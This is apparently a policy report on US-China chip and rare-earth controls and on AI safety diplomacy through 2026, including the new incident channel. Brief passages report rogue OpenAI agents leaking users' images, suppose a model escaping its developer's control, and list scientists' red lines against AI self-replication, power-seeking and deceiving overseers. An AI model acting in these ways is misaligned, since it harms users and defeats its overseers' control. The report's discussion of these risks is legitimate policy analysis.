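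On 9 October China announced its widest rare-earth controls so far. They added five elements and covered processing technology, some battery materials and industrial diamonds. For the first time they also applied to goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths, as American controls had long applied to foreign-made chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend both the Affiliates Rule and the October rare-earth controls for a year. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

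Most of China's October controls were not yet in force, so nobody could measure their effect on supply. The magnet shortage that spring had already shown what they might do, and the threat of another shortage seems to have been effective.

The truce mainly suspended each side's newest restrictions. The American controls on chips and chipmaking machines stayed in place, as did China's licensing requirements for the first seven rare earths it restricted (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

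### The H200 offer

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The chip calculates about as fast as an H100 and more than six times as fast as an H20, but it is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. Opponents of the controls, including Jensen Huang, had argued that a ban gave up a huge market and pushed China to make its own chips. Critics thought the sales would reduce the American lead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, and so help it build better frontier models.

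The offer had no measurable effect for months. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly licensed some Chinese buyers, but CSIS had found no reports of deliveries, because the Chinese Communist Party was restricting purchases. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that he saw "a paucity of orders" as Chinese companies tried to build up their own chips. He thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

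### Renewed measures and a short extension

In June 2026 the Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology firms as linked to China's military. China responded by barring 46 American companies from government contracts and putting ten on its export control list, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Seth notes in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* that no one in any country may supply these ten firms with Chinese goods that have possible military uses. Both producers are trying to build a supply chain outside China, so the export controls probably threatened America's future rare-earth supply more than its current supply.

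In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The truce narrowly survived both disputes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule from 9 November, when it was due to end, to 10 January 2027. China announced on the same day that it would extend the pause in its October controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The matching dates suggest that the two governments coordinated. On 24 November China also extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Global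 Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

| Measure | Imposed by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines (from 2022) | United States | In force, with H200 sales allowed under licence |
| Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | China | In force |
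| Wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States (December 2024) | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales of dual-use goods to US military users (December 2024) | China | In force |

These suspensions last two months, compared with a year for the first ones. Companies can hardly plan a mine or a chip order around such a short period. But it keeps pressure on Trump and Xi ahead of their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle the future of the tariff truce.

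### The November rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November, as Trump left for a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, the US finally acted against the renting of chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The first applies to data centres anywhere in the world that supply a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China or a few other places, such as Macau. Suppliers now need a licence to send these data centres advanced American chips. A data centre that was already serving these customers has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

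The second part requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The threshold in the first part is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 manages about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

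1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the efficiency assumed in the earlier calculations, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, so a Chinese developer can't easily avoid it by spreading one run over 50 small sites. The developer could still use separate sites below the threshold to answer users' questions, because that work needs much less communication between chips.

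The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would replace the Biden administration's tiered chip rule, but took 18 months to do so. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies in the meantime. Under the new rule, officials will judge each licence application separately, so how much computing power China loses will depend on how many licences they grant. The 90 days run until 17 February 2027, so the rule's effect on existing data centres won't be clear before then.

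Beijing replied within a day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Washington persisted, and on 23 November it blacklisted Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). China still extended its pause on the gallium ban the next day.

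### The countries in between

The governments that responded to the November rule did so cautiously. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their link with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, and that it was going through the details with American officials. A Thai vice-minister said her country did not want to be a transit hub for American goods on their way to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports these responses.

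Some enforcement had begun before the rule. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks, a sign that the chips had never been there. Three days before the rule came out, Malaysia said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips and, if so, whether legally.

These countries have good reason to cooperate, because the Bureau has said it may restrict imports from a country that tolerates evasion or make it harder for that country to buy advanced chips. But the exemption for American companies lets Microsoft or Google keep equipping data centres in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes two dilemmas for Southeast Asia: whether to align its technology with one of the great powers, and how to stop illegal diversion. The US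 rule makes stopping diversion more urgent, and it may also make Chinese equipment more attractive to countries deciding whether to align.

An AI agreement that tracked chips would need these governments to inspect buildings and report on customers. They are now learning to do this, but for one side. Beijing would have little reason to trust a reporting system built to keep chips away from China unless it could see the reports too.

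### The case that mutual vulnerability works

Junmin Wang, a sociologist writing for DigiChina, thinks the two governments have started to build institutions around their vulnerability to each other. They agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade was to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods on each side. Wang doubts that the boards will create trust, but expects them to make it harder for either side to wreck the truce with a surprise measure.

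The order of events in 2025 fits this reading well. Each side showed that it could cut off something the other needed, and each time they resumed negotiations within weeks. Washington's restraint on other disputes with China also fits. In December 2025, according to CSIS, the administration paused plans to punish China for the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American telephone networks because officials feared for the trade deal. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that when reporters asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

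This restraint would be a problem for an AI agreement that relied on trade penalties. Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the company was not blacklisted until November 2026. A Justice Department criminal inquiry may explain part of the delay. Even so, a government that takes two years to punish one company because it fears spoiling a trade deal may not punish a secret training run during the few months it lasts.

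The vulnerability also led the two governments to negotiate, though their talks barely covered AI chips. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides hadn't discussed chip export controls at all in Beijing in May. The truce was valuable because it stopped a trade war from getting worse, but neither side made a commitment on AI safety in return for chips or minerals.

### The case that controls destroy trust and dependence

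On the other reading, China learned from the controls that it could not rely on American chips, so it would no longer take them even when Washington offered them. Bessent's remark that H200 orders were scarce is good evidence for this reading, because an American official trying to show that the policy works would rather report strong Chinese demand.

However, the orders could be scarce for other reasons. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, so the shortage of orders reflects Beijing's choice more than a lack of need. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS suggests in the DigiChina forum that Taiwan made the choice harder, because Beijing can excuse reliance on Nvidia as temporary, but relying on Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the chips, is more embarrassing.

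Renting may also partly explain why Chinese orders for the H200 have been low. Until November a Chinese company could use Nvidia's newest chips in a Malaysian data centre, so it had less need for an older model at home. The new rule will help to distinguish between these explanations. If Chinese orders for the H200 rise in 2027 as rented computing becomes scarce, the self-sufficiency explanation will look weaker. If they stay low, Beijing must be willing to give up a lot for independence.

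China's progress in chipmaking tools is mixed evidence too. Its share of the market for planarisation machines jumped in 2023, the first full year of the controls, but it gained almost nothing in lithography, where foreign suppliers are most dominant. Earlier spending may explain part of the jump, but the controls also gave Chinese factories a strong reason to try domestic machines they might otherwise have ignored. The controls therefore probably sped up substitution mainly where it was feasible.

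The United States reacted to its own dependence in much the same way. In July 2025, three months after China's rare-earth licences began, the Pentagon agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for its output. Neither government seems to regard a truce as a reason to stop looking for other suppliers. Bessent said the United States wanted to "de-risk" without decoupling.

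The controls have damaged trust, but the damage is easy to overstate. Three days after the November rule, Trump and Xi met as planned and, by Bessent's account, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. New controls did not prevent this limited understanding, but they may make a more demanding one harder to reach, particularly one that requires China to let in inspectors from the country that is restricting its chips.

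Divisions within Washington add to the difficulty. After Bessent publicly criticised Commerce for acting late, the Bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a Bureau rule written by someone else. A Chinese negotiator would have to guess which department's policy would still be in force a year later.

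### Do the controls buy time for safety?

Some people defend the controls as a safety measure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies could slow them by a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully. The argument is reasonable given its premises, and Gan's model of a pause supports part of it, because a follower that is short of chips takes much longer to catch up. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the controls even if the delay did nothing for safety.

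The controls seem to have done much more to limit how many chips China has than how good its models are, so the size of any buffer they have created depends on which is measured. China is far behind the United States in computing power, even though smuggled chips add roughly two-thirds to what its companies officially own, on Epoch AI's central estimate, and rented computing adds more. Part of that gap would exist without controls, because American companies spend so much more. China's best public models, however, are only months behind.

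An American lead in AI also makes the technology safer only if developers use the extra time to slow down. Bessent described the lead as something to keep because he saw it as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In its November rule, the Bureau justified the restrictions by the risk that China would use AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and did not mention giving American developers time to slow down. If American companies try to preserve every month of their lead, the controls keep them ahead without slowing development.

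H200 sales would shrink the buffer, so people who accept Amodei's argument tend to oppose them. But the sales would also give Washington something to withhold if China broke an agreement. Since 2022 the United States has mostly chosen to preserve the buffer, and when it tried selling, China was reluctant to buy.

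## Observed behaviour: talks and agreements on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China discussed the dangers of AI while restricting each other's supplies of chips and minerals. By late 2026 they had agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that each government should warn the other of serious AI incidents. Neither agreement provides for inspections or requires developers to slow down.

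### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but the declaration did not require any government to change a law, test a model or report an accident. At the same summit, a smaller group made up mostly of American allies agreed to work on testing models before release. China did not join them. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused.

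Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

American officials got little from the meeting, partly because the delegations were poorly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans would have had to put technical questions, such as how Chinese developers test dangerous models, to diplomats.

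The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw them mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for AI safety and national security. Their public accounts differed in the same way. The White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

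In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said this publicly in 2022, but China had not. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written before the 2026 dialogue began, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

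The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still analyse the radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. Neither side proposed a way to check compliance, but neither leader had much reason to cheat, since few rulers would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. Because the promise was easy to make, it is weak evidence that the two governments would accept a limit they disliked.

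The Geneva talks had no second round. Asia Society reports that both the channel and the State Department post behind it disappeared when Donald Trump took office, mainly because of how they had been staffed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a former official who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found them uninterested.

### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

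Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing were alarmed by the abilities of the AI model Claude Mythos and quietly discussed reviving talks about an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it already had with China in other areas.

The two sides signed nothing on AI during the visit (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*), though China announced afterwards that there would be a new government dialogue. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind and concluded that strategic competition was unchanged. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) were more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two governments.

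There was little public sign of progress over the summer. On 7 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about rumours of AI talks within weeks, and its spokesperson said only that China and the US were in communication (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). Two days later, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

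Bessent proposed an AI incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The officials were there for their eighth round of trade talks with the United States. China's commerce ministry later described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

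Trump and Xi approved the channel in Washington within the week. Each government then published its own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
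| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing didn't confirm this. Asked by a reporter, the foreign ministry said it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to Beijing News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The ministry continued to use "AI" in its own documents.

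The use of the word "superintelligence" is mostly a matter of style, but it could cause trouble. Specialists use the word for systems far more capable than people, which would exclude every accident involving an ordinary model. Presumably neither government means that, but a definition would still help an official deciding whether to call Beijing.

The leaders also differed on how much more to do. Xi said in his opening remarks that the two countries should ensure AI's development "is always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An incident channel suited both leaders because it let Xi show concern about safety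 and didn't slow any American company.

### What the incident channel still lacks

When the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government appears to have published an answer since.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, shows what a fuller agreement might contain. A member must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed, or may cross, a border and could affect another country's safety. The report must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and its likely cause if known. Each member names an office that other countries can reach at any hour. The Chinese and American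 statements on AI contain no equivalent of these rules.

Choosing a threshold for reporting AI incidents is harder than for nuclear accidents, because there is no radiation to measure. Suppose American developers notice 1,000 strange events a year and five of them could hurt China. A rule loose enough to catch all five might also send Beijing 200 false alarms, and officials there would soon stop reading the warnings carefully. A stricter rule that produced only ten warnings might miss three of the five. In the week of the summit, Fortune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Reasonable people could disagree about whether another government needed to know.

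In November, Bessent described a direct channel through which the United States or China could promptly report serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). On a narrow reading, this would cover an American model that escaped its developer's control but not a criminal gang in a third country using a modified Chinese one. It might also leave out the theft of a model, which could be the most urgent thing to report.

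In most cases, a company would know about an AI incident before its government did. If a developer can wait a week before telling Washington, a hotline from Washington to Beijing saves very little time. In September, OpenAI called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats.

A hotline between governments is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline that political leaders can refuse to answer is least reliable in a crisis. It might be more reliable if it were staffed by technical experts on both sides who already knew each other, had instructions to reply and practised with harmless test messages. Neither government has publicly named such staff or said which ministry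 would employ them.

Even a warning sent promptly may be hard to believe, as in RAND's simulated attack on Los Angeles. Technical evidence, such as a sample of the malicious code or the addresses of the infected machines, would make the warning more credible and help the recipient repair its own systems. But the sender would be revealing a weakness that its rival could exploit, so the two sides would need to agree in advance what the recipient could do with the information.

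### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

On 10 November Bessent said Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. This exchange would go further than warnings, because each side would learn something about how the other tries to prevent accidents.

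The November session probably did not take place. Bessent's speech left it unclear whether the dialogue had begun. According to Newsroom America's summary, he said that it had, but Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, report that the two countries were still establishing it. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced within a week that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

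Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Neither account mentions military AI.

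The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement on that subject. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in several ways. He first said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

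These descriptions would have quite different effects. A ship's defences may have to shoot down a missile within seconds, without waiting for anyone's approval. A rule about "any military decisions" would forbid that, while a rule about major operations would allow it. The weaker rule would also let AI choose the targets in an offensive once a general had approved it.

The Chinese accounts do not mention the agreement Bessent described, and there are at least two possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to something about weapons that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have repeated his usual phrase about human control, which Bessent took as a more specific promise. Bessent had reason to present the trip as a success, and called the agreement one of its major achievements. Until the two governments publish a common text, it is safer to treat his statement as an American report of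 a conversation than as evidence that China has accepted a rule.

China and the United States could still include a sentence on military AI in either of two planned documents. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call "constructive strategic stability". In September they had also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Reuters expects Trump and Xi to settle trade matters, namely the tariff cuts and the future of the truce, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

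The table compares these results with the five forms of cooperation, from warnings up to verified limits.

| Meeting | What the two governments agreed | Closest form of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI could do catastrophic harm | None: a shared description of the danger |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No published result | Exchange of practice, attempted |
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Common standard, taken on trust |
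| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a new dialogue, by China's account | None: a promise to talk |
| New York trade talks, September 2026 | No separate result on AI | Exchange of views |
| Washington, September 2026 | To set up an incident channel | Warnings, with the rules still missing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People take part in major military action, by Bessent's account | Common standard, with no joint text |

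The two common standards are near the top of this table, but both are about how armed forces use AI. Neither would affect how a company trains or tests a model, which is where loss of control would probably begin. The two governments have not agreed to any joint research or verified limits.

### AI as an item in the trade talks

In 2024 diplomats and security officials handled the talks on AI and met once, in Geneva. In 2026 the talks moved to Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations and have direct access to their presidents. Their teams had already met for eight rounds. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management in September looked like an effort to make stability in the relationship last longer.

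The arrangement also makes AI talks depend on the trade truce, which the two governments now renew for two months at a time. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the truce would have a 53% chance of lasting a year. The talks could continue after the truce ended, but China has suspended useful contacts over unrelated disputes before, including climate talks and several military channels after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. If an incident channel stopped working during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, the two governments would be without it when a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

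Trade officials are also the wrong people to judge whether a model has escaped its developer's control or whether a weapon allows enough human judgment. They can bring in experts, as China's foreign ministry did at Geneva when it brought the science ministry and the internet regulator to support it. But the trade teams, who also have to deal with tariffs and soybeans, would still decide what reached the leaders.

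Trade officials have so far kept access to chips separate from AI safety, although they could in principle link the two. This separation made the September agreement easier, because neither side had to settle their largest technology dispute first. It also means that China's access to chips does not depend on whether it cooperates on safety. Brookings lists the dialogue's relationship to chip export controls among the issues the two governments need to settle, along with who attends, how to treat open-weight models, and China's access to American models.

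Cooperation on AI safety remained separate from the chip dispute in November, when Xi called for closer coordination despite the new American rule on overseas data centres. Neither country has much reason to abandon a warning system over a chip dispute, because the system requires so little of either.

### What sceptics and supporters expect

Americans who doubt that the two governments will cooperate most often say that both want to win. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a way to compete makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The Heritage Foundation expects future talks to manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts.

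Most supporters expect small results but think they are worth having. In an article carried by ThePrint, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI incidents an important starting point. In the same article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that both sides were motivated to manage a crisis that crossed borders. He also said that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. American politicians often make the same complaint about China, so both sides could learn something simply by explaining their rules to each other.

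George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that agriculture was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early successes there could build trust. This is plausible, but buying soybeans benefits a government immediately, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence that it would admit to a dangerous accident.

The Fudan scholars think the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI are promising. Their optimism fits official policy, so it is hard to tell how independent their judgment is. But Chinese officials give the bilateral talks a more limited role than American supporters do. When a reporter asked whether the new dialogue meant China had accepted an American approach to governing AI, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel. He also said that China was willing to keep talking to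 Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

### The United Nations and China's proposed AI organisation

The United States and China have cooperated at the United Nations on resolutions that committed them to little. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries develop AI.

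In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel's job is to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits without recommending policies. These summaries could help with one of the problems in the models of trust, where restraint fails because one government doubts that its rival takes the danger seriously. But the panel's work excludes military AI, and it has no power to inspect. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. The Assembly planned the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

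China also wants a new institution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal is aimed largely at developing countries that want access to the technology. It is in some ways the reverse of O'Keefe's chip club, since China would be a founder and the United States would have to decide whether to join. The United States looks unlikely to do so. Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

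With nearly 200 members, the UN is also a poor place to exchange sensitive test results or report an accident within the hour. It is better at spreading rules that the leading powers have already accepted and at giving a say to the chip-importing countries, which take no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. It can also draw attention to dangers. The day before the September summit began, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI.

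### Unofficial talks between experts

Scientists have agreed on more detailed limits than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, bring together prominent Western and Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross:

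- It should not copy or improve itself without people's approval and help.
- It should not take actions that unduly increase its own power.
- It should not help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.
- It should not persistently deceive its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

In Venice that September, the scientists called for governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on the danger that advanced systems might deceive the people in charge of them. The incident channel resembles part of the Venice proposal, but that doesn't prove the scientists caused it, and the alarm over Mythos came much closer in time to the decision.

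Another Track 2 dialogue is closer to government. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao Qian is deputy director, have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. The participants compiled a modest shared glossary of AI terms. The two governments could benefit from something similar now that one is preparing for "SI incidents" and the other for "AI incidents".

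Because Track 2 participants don't represent governments, they can explore ideas that would embarrass an official and keep talking when governments stop. They can also reach agreement more easily, since a scientist can sign a red line without having to persuade an army to give up a cyber weapon.

### Restraint without an agreement

Companies acting alone have made some of the biggest recent sacrifices to slow AI development. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back his company's development too. Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious security risk, so Anthropic's restraint may not last if the gap closes.

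The Chinese developer Moonshot made a narrower sacrifice the following month. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but it was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Anyone who can download a model's weights may also be able to train it on the material its developer removed.

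These decisions need no treaty, inspectors or trust between governments, and they show that competition doesn't always force a company to do everything it can. If a rival can see them, they could also give it some of the confidence that mutual restraint requires. Outsiders can check Moonshot's claim fairly easily by running a hacking test on the model. A slowdown inside an American laboratory is much harder to observe from Beijing, and the company can end it without telling anyone.

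A rival may also see restraint as a way of keeping an advantage, as Chinese officials did when American companies withheld their strongest hacking models from the public. An offer to help repair Chinese networks, or a warning about the most dangerous security flaws, would have made it easier to believe that the motive was safety.
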